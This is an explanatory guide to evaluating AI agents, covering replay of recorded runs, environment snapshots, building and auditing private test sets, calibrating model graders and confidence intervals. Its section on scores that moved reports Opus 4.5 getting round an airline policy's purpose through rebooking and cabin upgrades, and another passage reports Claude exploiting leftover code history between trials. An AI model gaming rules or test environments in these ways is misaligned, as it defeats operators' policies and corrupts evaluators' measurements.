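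Chronicle also has gaps that the kettle shop would soon run into. It can't yet raise a recorded error again at a stubbed boundary, so the shop couldn't directly replay the refund tool's timeout. It doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel. If a programmer forgets to mark a call, that call runs live during the replay and the count check won't detect it. The check also misses changes in order. If new code issued a refund before confirming the customer's identity, the counts would still match as long as both steps were stubbed and each happened once. A live tool does real work, so a test of the refund tool should run against a copy of the shop's accounts, or it may send real money.

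A recorded reply may also no longer fit the steps that come after the change. In the trade test, the team could save a model call by stubbing agent 2 with its recorded reply. But that reply followed a completed sale, and the new tool has just blocked the order. The reply would be wrong, yet the count check would pass because the model is still called once. This does no harm if the test only checks whether the tool blocked the order, but it would matter if the test also graded the message to the customer. The replay system that Luan and colleagues built is stricter. Before it returns a saved result, it compares the content of the new request with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

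### Restoring the environment

A forked run avoids stale replies because nothing after the fork comes from the record. But it needs a working copy of the environment as it was at the fork, which a transcript alone can't provide.

One way to restore the environment to a point partway through a run is to start from a fresh copy and repeat the agent's recorded actions. *MemGym* (2026), a test environment for agents' memory, does this for coding tasks up to the point where the agent would first have to compress its history, then continues live with a different memory method. The other way is to take a snapshot. Saving files and restarting the tools for every alternative can be slow and use a lot of memory, so *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies a running session instead.

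Either method may leave something out. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how closely they could reproduce old runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated email, music, payment and other apps. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, without calling a model, and compared the results with the archive.

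The researchers controlled random numbers in two ways. A program usually gets these numbers from a generator, which produces a fixed sequence determined by a starting value called a seed. In the first setting, they set the generator to the benchmark's declared seed once, at the start of the run. In the second, they also reset it to that seed before every step. They ran each case twice in each setting and counted it as reproduced only if both attempts matched.

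| What had to match | Seed set at the start | Seed reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

(One run never finished, so its final state is unknown.)

Most of the gap in the first row comes from login tokens, the strings apps issue to show that a user has signed in. AppWorld gives each token a random expiry time, so a different random number produces a different string. These differing strings accounted for 25 of the 29 runs that failed the strictest comparison in the first setting. All but the unfinished one still ended with the right database and verdict. In the other four, the printed output matched, but the phone app's database contained different rows. Runs with at most one login matched in both settings. Of the 30 runs with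 more logins, one matched in the first setting and 27 in the second.

If the team only wants to know whether a failed run still fails, comparing the verdict is enough. If a live agent will take over, the printed output matters too, because the agent will read it and may act on it.

Even the strictest comparison can miss a difference that affects later steps. Liu and Lu examined one run with 20 logins that had passed this comparison in both settings. At the end of the run, they instructed each restored copy to send a password reset code. The apps returned the same response but stored different codes, because their random number generators had reached different points in their sequences. When the researchers set the same seed just before the instruction, the codes matched.

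Resetting the seed had also made all 20 logins in that run return the same token, while the other setting produced 20 different ones. The comparison couldn't detect this because the run printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then cancelled the latest token by logging out and tried to create a playlist with the first. The app created the playlist when the tokens differed but refused when they were identical, because the logout had cancelled the first one too. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so a copy of the database wouldn't have included it.

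These runs came from a May 2024 GPT-4o model on an old version of AppWorld, so the counts are a poor guide to how often replay works for current agents. But the differences come from the apps and the random generator, which a newer model wouldn't change. Liu and Lu didn't measure how often these differences would change a team's conclusion about a bug or a fix.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar fault in snapshots. They used a test environment in which tools fail at random, and a fixed program in place of a model. At 24 points they took a snapshot, restored it five times and let each copy continue. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots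 included the environment's data but not its position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

A team that tests its snapshots by comparing two copies would have seen perfect agreement here and trusted a faulty method. It needs to compare a restored copy with the original run, and to do so step by step, because the final grade was the same in every case that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested. The kettle shop could restore a saved run to its halfway point, repeat the remaining recorded actions and compare each tool's response with the recorded one. Apart from the database, a snapshot is most likely to be missing the clock, open login sessions and the state of any random generator.

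### Replacing the model

Suppose the shop has records of its current model and a cheaper one handling the same requests, and wants to know whether the cheaper model could take over after the agent has looked up the order. Joining the first half of one record to the result of the other would cost nothing, but it may not show what would happen, because each action in an agent run changes the input to the next model call. Developers of *routers*, programs that send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, often evaluate them from recorded answers in a similar way. This works for single questions because the choice of model doesn't change the question.

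Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly this makes a recording useless. The study ran mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using two open Qwen3 models with about 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. One model first worked through a task alone. Gonuguntla then created two forks of that run at each of two points, 30% and 70% of the way through. To start each fork, a fresh container repeated the recorded commands, and the model received the recorded message history. The other model took over in one fork, and the original model continued in the other as a control.

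The controls are needed because a fork can differ from the original run even when the model is unchanged. Restoration was almost perfect, with all but one of 11,702 repeated commands ending with the same return code as in the original run. The differences in the controls therefore come mostly from variation in the model's replies at temperature zero.

The table shows how much of the original run remained valid after each fork, measured as the share of the original's remaining commands that the new run matched before the first difference.

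| Change of model | Point of the fork | Still valid, same model | Still valid, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | Early | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large | Late | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small | Early | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large to small | Late | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early change of model, about three-quarters of the forks differed from the recording at the first command. The measure compares the exact text of each command, so two models that list the same folder with slightly different commands would count as different. But the same rule applied to the controls, and they stayed valid for much longer.

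In the controls, the small model departed from its own recording in more than 90% of forks and the large one in about half, even though both ran at temperature zero. Gonuguntla attributes this gap to the different formats in which the server stored the two models' numbers. But the models also differ in size, so the study can't separate the effect of format from that of size.

Gonuguntla then tested whether recordings could at least predict the result of a switch. The prediction for each task came from the second model's own recorded run of that task. Predictions matched the live forks 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the live fork was a success, the prediction was always wrong, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

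Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were small by 2026 standards, and each had a limit of 50 steps and a short context, so they solved only 0% to 3% of tasks on their own. Recordings could predict outcomes better for agents that usually succeed, since those agents might reach the same result through different steps. The finding about validity is more reliable because it doesn't depend on whether the agents succeed. A recorded tool result is the output of the old model's command, and the new model usually sends a different one.

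A team can use a recorded run to test changes to the code around a model, because it can hold the model's decisions fixed and see what the new code does with them. To judge a new model, or new instructions for the old one, the team needs live runs in a restored environment.

### Telling a real improvement from a second chance

With live runs, luck can again affect the result. Suppose an agent fails, and the team restores the run, changes one step and sees the agent succeed. The change may have helped, or the agent may just have done better on its second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to distinguish between these explanations.

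Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer, including refunds, cancellations and stock corrections. When a run fails, another model reads the transcript and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the environment by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the recording byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times over. For the placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. If the replacement is action a′ at step t, the original is aₜ, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

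$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t).$$

If four of the five runs succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds after the original action, the score is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the score would be 80.

Some runs are too unstable for this kind of test. Canale and Soulis restarted each of 143 runs five times with its original action. They kept failed runs that succeeded in at most one restart and successful runs that succeeded in at least four, which left 103. In the failed runs they kept, the agent recovered without a replacement action only 3.5% of the time on average, so a success after a replacement was probably due to the replacement. Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models that proposed replacements, at 51 points, but the differences between the models were too uncertain to rank them.

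The kettle shop could do the same with its own failures. Before concluding that a new instruction fixed the $90 refund, it should also restart the run several times with the old instruction. If the agent asks for $40 in most of those restarts, the original failure was partly bad luck, and the shop can't learn much about the new instruction from this run.

### What old conversations can show about a new model

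A team can learn about a new model from old records without restoring the whole environment by giving the model a recorded conversation up to a certain point and asking it to write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this before releasing a model. The company removes the old model's response from recent conversations, has the new model write another and counts how often undesirable behaviour appears, such as lying about the use of a tool. Across several releases, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate after release. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, an estimate with that error would be about 7 or 15.

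This doesn't conflict with Gonuguntla's results, because the recording only sets up the situation and the new model generates a new response. OpenAI mostly simulates one response per conversation and measures how often a model behaves in a certain way, not whether it can finish a job. The shop could use the method to check whether a new model asks for proof of identity when a customer demands a refund.

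Agents are harder to simulate, since their next response may involve many tool calls. OpenAI tried simulating them with 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents, using another language model to imitate the tools. That model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of outside services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to identify the real one. When the simulator had all these resources, the third model chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper, notes that the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a substantially different path. A convincing imitation may also be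 wrong about a fact that decides the task, such as whether a payment went through.

The kettle shop's database is small enough to copy, so real tools in a restored environment are the safer choice. The team also has to decide where each run should start. A new model that takes over halfway inherits the old model's work, including any order the old model found and any mistake it made. Starting halfway is the right test if the new model will take over halfway in real use, or if the team wants to test one difficult moment from a past failure. If the new model will handle every request from the first message, the test should start there too.

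## How is a private test set built and graded?

A live run is informative only if the task is sound and the grader marks it correctly, so most of the work of building a private test set is writing tasks and checking graders.

### Where the tasks come from

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. The easiest sources are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks the team already does by hand before each release. At the kettle shop, these would supply the plain $40 refund, the $90 refund that should have been $40 and the refund tool that timed out. Anthropic advises prioritizing the failures that affect users most.

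Complaints miss some failures, since a customer who receives too much money, for example, may never report it. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which builds on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, recommends using a cheap model to search saved transcripts for these failures. The model can group similar runs and flag those with odd sequences of tool calls, including runs where the agent succeeded in a suspicious way. A person then decides which runs should become tasks. Buleandra also suggests copying a public benchmark's format, such as how it states tasks and defines success, and filling it with the team's own cases.

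Adding tests indiscriminately can do harm. When a test fails, developers usually adjust the agent's instructions until it passes, so every test pushes the agent towards some behaviour. *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, from the agent-software company LangChain, warns that a team with hundreds of loosely chosen tests may improve its score without improving the agent. LangChain records what each test measures, and it tags tests by ability so that a developer who changes the file tools can run only the file tests.

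### Writing a task that two people would mark alike

According to Anthropic, a task is good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt and could pass the task themselves. Published tasks don't always meet this standard. *SABER* (2025) points out that some customers in *τ-bench*'s retail tasks ask to "pay with the credit card" when they have several cards on file. One expert might accept any of the cards, while another might fail an agent that didn't ask which one. The task writer can prevent this disagreement by naming the card in the request or by making the agent's success depend on asking which card to use.

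A task is also unfair if the grader checks something the agent could not have known. Anthropic found that a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests looked in one particular place. If a strong model fails a task every time across many trials, Anthropic first suspects a flaw in the task.

Each task needs a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders. For the kettle refund, this is a short series of tool calls that leaves one $40 refund in the database. The team should run this solution through the real graders to catch mistakes such as a mistyped order number in the expected result.

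The set also needs cases in which the agent should not act. If every task ends in a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets full marks. To avoid this problem when testing web search in its Claude app, Anthropic included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The kettle shop could add a customer who fails the identity check, a request for $140 and an order that it has already refunded. In these tasks, the grader should check that the database is unchanged. It should also check that the agent explained the refusal or passed the case to a colleague, because an agent that did nothing would leave the database unchanged too.

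### Clean starts and a held-out part

Every trial should begin from a fresh copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history that previous trials had left behind.

A fresh copy is harder to provide when the agent works across many systems. Buleandra described a startup whose agent repairs servers, for which the practical solution was to build a simulated group of servers that could be rewound and fill it with realistic data and faults. The kettle shop needs only a copy of its database and a stand-in for the payment service. It should also keep the date the agent sees constant, or the correct answer to a task about a 30-day return period will change after a month. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned version of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, leaves out tasks that had become impossible because their dates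 were in the past.

Before anyone improves the agent, the team should set aside perhaps a quarter of the tasks as a held-out set. Developers read transcripts from the other tasks and adjust the agent. They run the held-out set rarely, for instance before a release, because even a hidden set becomes less useful if it guides too many decisions. Tasks based on the same incident should all go in the same set. Otherwise, the shop might tune its agent on the $90 refund and then mistake success on an $80 version for evidence of a broader improvement. With 40 tasks, the held-out set has only ten, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

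### One bug fix, turned into a task

The kettle shop's developers also use a coding agent and want to test it on their own repository. They choose a bug they fixed in September. A customer had paid $40 for a kettle and received $15 back because it arrived late. The kettle also turned out to be cracked, so a colleague pressed "refund in full". The code ignored the earlier refund, and the shop sent the customer another $40.

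The developers start from the last commit (saved version of the code) before the fix. They install the versions of other software that the shop used at the time and store everything in a container image. *AInsteinBench* (2025) uses the same method for past pull requests in scientific software. The developers also delete the later history from the agent's copy because it contains the fix.

Next they write a new request that describes the wrong and right behaviour but leaves the solution to the agent. The original pull request's description, "subtract earlier refunds in refund_full", gives away the fix. The original complaint, "customer got $55 for a $40 kettle??", doesn't explain what the code should do when there is nothing left to refund. To build *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs, researchers used coding agents to write reports of past bugs and likewise told them not to mention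 the fix. Agents also checked that each bug was present in the starting version.

The September fix came with two tests. One checks that a full refund pays $25 after an earlier refund of $15. The other calls "remaining_balance", a function that the developers had created as part of the fix. A coding agent couldn't guess that name, so the test would reject a correct solution that lacked it. The developers replace it with a test of what the code does when nothing is left to refund. They also add a test with two earlier refunds. The finished task looks like this:

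```yaml
id: double-refund-01
start_commit: a91c04e
image: shop-backend@sha256:5d1f...
request: |
  A customer paid $40 and received a $15 refund. A later "full" refund
  sent another $40. A full refund should pay only what is left.
  If nothing is left, raise RefundError and send no payment.
fail_to_pass:
  - $15 already refunded: full refund pays $25
  - $15 and $10 already refunded: full refund pays $15
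  - $40 already refunded: RefundError and no payment
pass_to_pass: all 64 existing payment tests
reference_solution: fixes/double-refund.patch
part: held-out
```

The agent sees the request and the code but none of the other fields. After the agent stops, the evaluation harness runs the tests, all of which must pass, as in SWE-bench. Before using the task, the developers try the grader on four versions of the code.

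| Version of the code | Expected verdict | If the verdict is different |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Fail | The tests don't detect the bug |
| The September fix | Pass | The task or environment is broken |
| A correct fix with another design | Pass | The tests are too strict |
| A fix that subtracts only the latest refund | Fail | The tests cover too little |

The faulty fix in the last row would have passed the original $25 test, but it fails the new one because it pays $30 after refunds of $15 and $10.

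Tests are a safer way to grade attempts here than similarity to the old fix. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a past pull request becomes a request to fix a bug in how a named module reads dataset metadata, and an attempt succeeds if it matches the historical change under a chosen measure. Grading by similarity is easier to automate, but it can penalise an agent for finding a different fix that works just as well.

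### Code, model and human graders

The tests above are code graders, which suit coding tasks because software either behaves as required or doesn't. But most private test sets also contain something that code can't grade.

| Grader | Works well for | Main weakness | Example at the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Facts that a program can look up | Rejects valid answers its writer didn't expect | Is there exactly one $40 refund on this order? |
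| Model | Explanations, tone and open-ended answers | Makes errors that can look reasonable | Did the agent explain the refusal correctly? |
| Person | Specialist or disputed cases | Slow and expensive, and people may disagree | Was a $10 goodwill payment sensible? |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a model where code is too rigid, and with people mainly to check the other two. Code can still grade inaccurately. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled more than 1,300 runs by web agents, and the tasks' own rule-based checks had rejected many runs that the experts considered valid, so some agents' published success rates were too low.

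A model grader needs the transcript or the database changes, not only the agent's closing message, and it needs narrow questions, which are easier to grade consistently than broad ones. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) describes a benchmark of 43 tasks from companies' established code, with 750 specific criteria that experts checked. Its grader agreed with the experts' consensus 95.2% of the time. The best of 11 combinations of model and harness met the whole request in only 14.0% of tasks. Anthropic suggests grading each quality in a separate model call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. With separate grades, the kettle shop could report identity checks, refunds and explanations individually, and see whether a failed agent got halfway or went wrong immediately.

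### Checking the outcome or the steps

Anthropic found that tests were brittle when they required an agent to make specific tool calls in a set order, because agents often find valid routes that the test writer didn't anticipate. For example, an agent may handle a refund correctly without following the steps the team would use.

In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required certain tool calls in a fixed order caught all 50 prepared faults in which an agent used the wrong tool, and it raised no false alarms on prepared clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that a more flexible set of rules had passed. Some of the 27 may contain real faults, since the flexible rules appear to miss wrong-tool errors. Even so, a team that tested the strict rule only on the prepared examples would have thought it was perfect, without learning that it rejected more than half of these other runs.

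A step is itself a requirement if skipping it would be wrong even when the outcome is right. For example, the shop's agent has to confirm a customer's identity before a refund, even if the customer later proves to be genuine. The grader should check that this happened before the payment and ignore the order of the other steps.

Strict checks also work for very simple tasks. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give the example of asking an agent about the weather and checking that it calls the web search tool. They recommend more flexible checks of the result for complex tasks, where an unexpected approach may be correct.

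Outcome grading gives a quick solution and a wasteful one the same score, so a team may want to measure efficiency separately. LangChain checks correctness first and then compares each run with an ideal one. In its example, the ideal run finds the local time and weather in 4 steps and about 8 seconds. A correct run that takes 6 steps and 14 seconds still passes, but the team can see that it took 1.5 times as many steps and 1.75 times as long.

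An agent's steps are most useful for explaining why it failed. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends judging the whole task first, recording the first thing that went wrong, and examining individual steps after learning which kinds of task fail most.

### Calibrating a model grader

To calibrate a model grader, the team compares its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same runs. People should label the runs first. For *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people independently labelled a sample to check whether the rubric worked for humans before the researchers compared the model with them. If two colleagues often disagree, the team should fix the rubric before blaming the model. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts. They had the same information as the model, so any disagreement came from judgement, not missing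 evidence.

Suppose the kettle shop labels 100 transcripts by whether the agent explained its refund decision correctly, then runs the model grader on the same transcripts.

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Model grader: fail | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model agrees with the people on 87 transcripts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

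$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.87. The chance agreement, p_e, is calculated from how often each side gives "pass" and "fail", and is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.71. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

For a team, the columns of the table are more useful than either summary. The grader accepts 95% of the good runs (76 of 80) but also 45% of the bad ones (9 of 20). If the agent's true pass rate is p, the grader will report on average

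$$0.95p+0.45(1-p).$$

A real improvement from 80% to 90% would appear as a change from 85% to 90%, half its true size, which the shop could easily miss. The formula also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes with both agents. If one agent writes confident messages that hide its errors from the grader, the worse agent may score higher. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which uses 931 expert-labelled runs by phone agents, warns that a grader that is wrong on 10% to 15% of runs can change agents' rankings substantially.

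In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders, collecting about 541,000 judgements on three public sets of labels. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, the models matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, although the researchers attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one-third, which would turn 85% into a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because their percentages leave out pairs that people had called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A team that compares agreement figures should check that they cover the same cases.

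Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. A grader's rank on public data may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it applies a refund policy, which is more reason to calibrate it on one's own transcripts.

A grader can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it saw the same pair, with a score of 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased grader would be at 50%. Repeating the test would never reveal this, but swapping the order does. The swap matters if the shop asks a model which of two agents did better, though not if the model grades one transcript at a time. (The study used chatbot answers and a single prompt, with built-in reasoning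 switched off in the models that have it, so the exact figures may not apply to agent graders.)

A grader can agree well with the labels for the wrong reason. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders blind to the quality the labels were meant to measure still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The kettle shop can check for this by editing transcripts. The verdict should change if someone changes the refund in a passing transcript from $40 to $90, but not if they only make the closing message longer or more polite.

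Calibration applies to one version of a grader, so Arize advises repeating it when the grader's model or the mix of tasks changes. The grader should also quote the passage behind each verdict, so that a colleague can check it without reading the whole transcript. Cases where the model and the people disagree deserve the most attention, since they often show a gap in the rubric.

### Scores that moved when someone checked

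CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's developers, reports that the score rose to 78% when the model moved from their own harness to Claude Code, and that grading repairs then raised it to 95%.

To allow for small variations, the developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was that single number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader marked 96.12 wrong. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight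 tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

These faults went unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%. Some appeared only when a stronger agent solved a task by a correct method that the developers hadn't expected. A private test set therefore needs another check whenever a much better agent is tested, starting with the tasks that agent still fails. The same corrections should apply to every agent. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a hand-checked score, so its 95% isn't comparable with the other entries.

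Sometimes the disagreement is about what counts as success. The airline policy in *τ²-bench* forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and refusing them was graded as the correct response. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model got around the rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then moved the flight. Both followed the policy's wording and gave the customer what they wanted, but they defeated the policy's apparent purpose, so an airline might be right to fail them. Two experts could reasonably disagree about the grade, and the task doesn't specify whether such workarounds are acceptable.

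After Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%, turning a tie into a ten-point gap. Anthropic sells both models, which is a reason for caution about its corrections, but the benchmark's developer, Sierra, later adopted several of them, along with many from an audit by Amazon. Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy included a statement that it was meant to prevent every way of making a change. The kettle shop could likewise state that its $100 limit applies to the whole order. Otherwise, an agent might issue two refunds of $70.

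Errors can also make an agent look better than it is. Buleandra compared two models on data-analysis tasks, and the newer one led by nine points. Before reporting the gain, he read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model habitually added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This happened to avoid a bug in the harness, and much of the lead disappeared after he fixed the bug. He couldn't have learned this from the score alone, because the newer model really had passed more tasks. A team that sees a large gain should read both agents' transcripts for the tasks where their results differ.

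### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Large public benchmarks have the same problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

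OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company used an automated filter to examine each task's instructions, its tests, and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and the company then reviewed these in two ways.

Coding agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task in its own repository, where they could run tests and study nearby code. This helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those a programmer could fill by examining the repository. The agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

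Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, judging it from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The faults fell into four types, all of which could have occurred in the kettle shop's double-refund task.

| Fault | Effect | In the double-refund task |
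|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail | A test calls "remaining_balance", a name the agent can't know |
| Underspecified request | The tests require behaviour that nobody described | The request doesn't say what to do when nothing is left |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | The tests try only one earlier refund |
| Misleading request | The agent aims for the wrong behaviour | The request says to block second refunds, but the tests expect $25 |

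The engineers and agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Low-coverage tests are easy to miss because nothing looks wrong when an incomplete solution passes.

Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. But the reviewers knew that every task they saw was already suspected of being broken, which may have made them more willing to call it broken. Models can also pass tasks labeled broken. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Subtracting 30% from the benchmark's maximum therefore wouldn't give the highest fair score.

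OpenAI traces the faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues, often after a long discussion, and they write tests to check one particular change. They don't intend either to be a complete specification for someone outside the project. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch.

### Would a small team's tests survive the same audit?

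Many of them probably wouldn't, at least in their first version. The kettle shop's double-refund task, which comes from the same kind of material as SWE-Bench Pro, originally had tests with two of the four faults. Keeping a test set small doesn't prevent faults either. Specialists built the original airline set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, but Princeton's page for it lists known problems with the grading or instructions in 24 of its 50 tasks.

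Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks for agents that use tools. At the coding and tool-use rates, a private set of 40 tasks would contain about six to eight with major faults. This estimate is rough because the model sometimes flags faults that aren't there and misses others.

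A team building a private test set has some advantages over the developers of a public benchmark. It can ask the person who wrote the original fix what the code was supposed to do, read every task, and correct a task the same afternoon without making a public leaderboard inconsistent. But it has less time. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a set of 50 would take one person most of a year.

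Models can do much of the checking. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and ask it to find contradictions. Checking 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15. In another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, this method found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution opened another. The instructions for another task required drugs as chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader checked for their names. People had reviewed both tasks several times. Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors overlook such faults because they know the solution too well to notice what the instructions leave out.

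A person still has to decide whether each fault the models report is real. Experts had found 24 faults in the biology tasks, and the five models together found 83.3% of them. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 54.2% with the same method, and that only 38.7% of its findings exactly matched a fault on the experts' list. Some of the others may have been real faults that the experts had missed. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues also gave their auditor the transcripts of agents' attempts, and it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix.

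The kettle shop's developers could give a model the request and the hidden tests and ask which tests require something the request doesn't mention. Low-coverage tests need a different approach, since OpenAI's agents often missed them. The developers could ask a model to write several plausible but wrong solutions, confirm that each one is wrong, and run them through the grader. They could then add tests to catch any that pass.

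## How many tasks and repeats does a comparison need?

Even with sound tasks and a well-calibrated grader, a score depends partly on luck. Suppose the kettle shop runs its agent once on each of 30 tasks and it passes 21, or 70%. Another 30 requests from the same support queue would probably give a different score, and a second run on the same 30 might too.

### The uncertainty in one pass rate

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, because testers want to know about an ability and not about those particular tasks. The true value is the pass rate on the whole pool. For n pass/fail tasks with an observed pass rate of p̂, the standard error is

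$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent passes 21 of 30 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 percentage points. The standard method for a 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 54% to 86%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true pass rate in 95% of tests.

This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Thirty results are often too few. If the agent passed all 30 tasks, its standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval for small tests. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

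$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

It runs from 52% to 83% for 21 passes in 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 in 30.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often different 95% intervals contained the true pass rate. The t interval below is the standard method, adjusted slightly for small samples. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results.

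| Tasks | t interval | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 83.5% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
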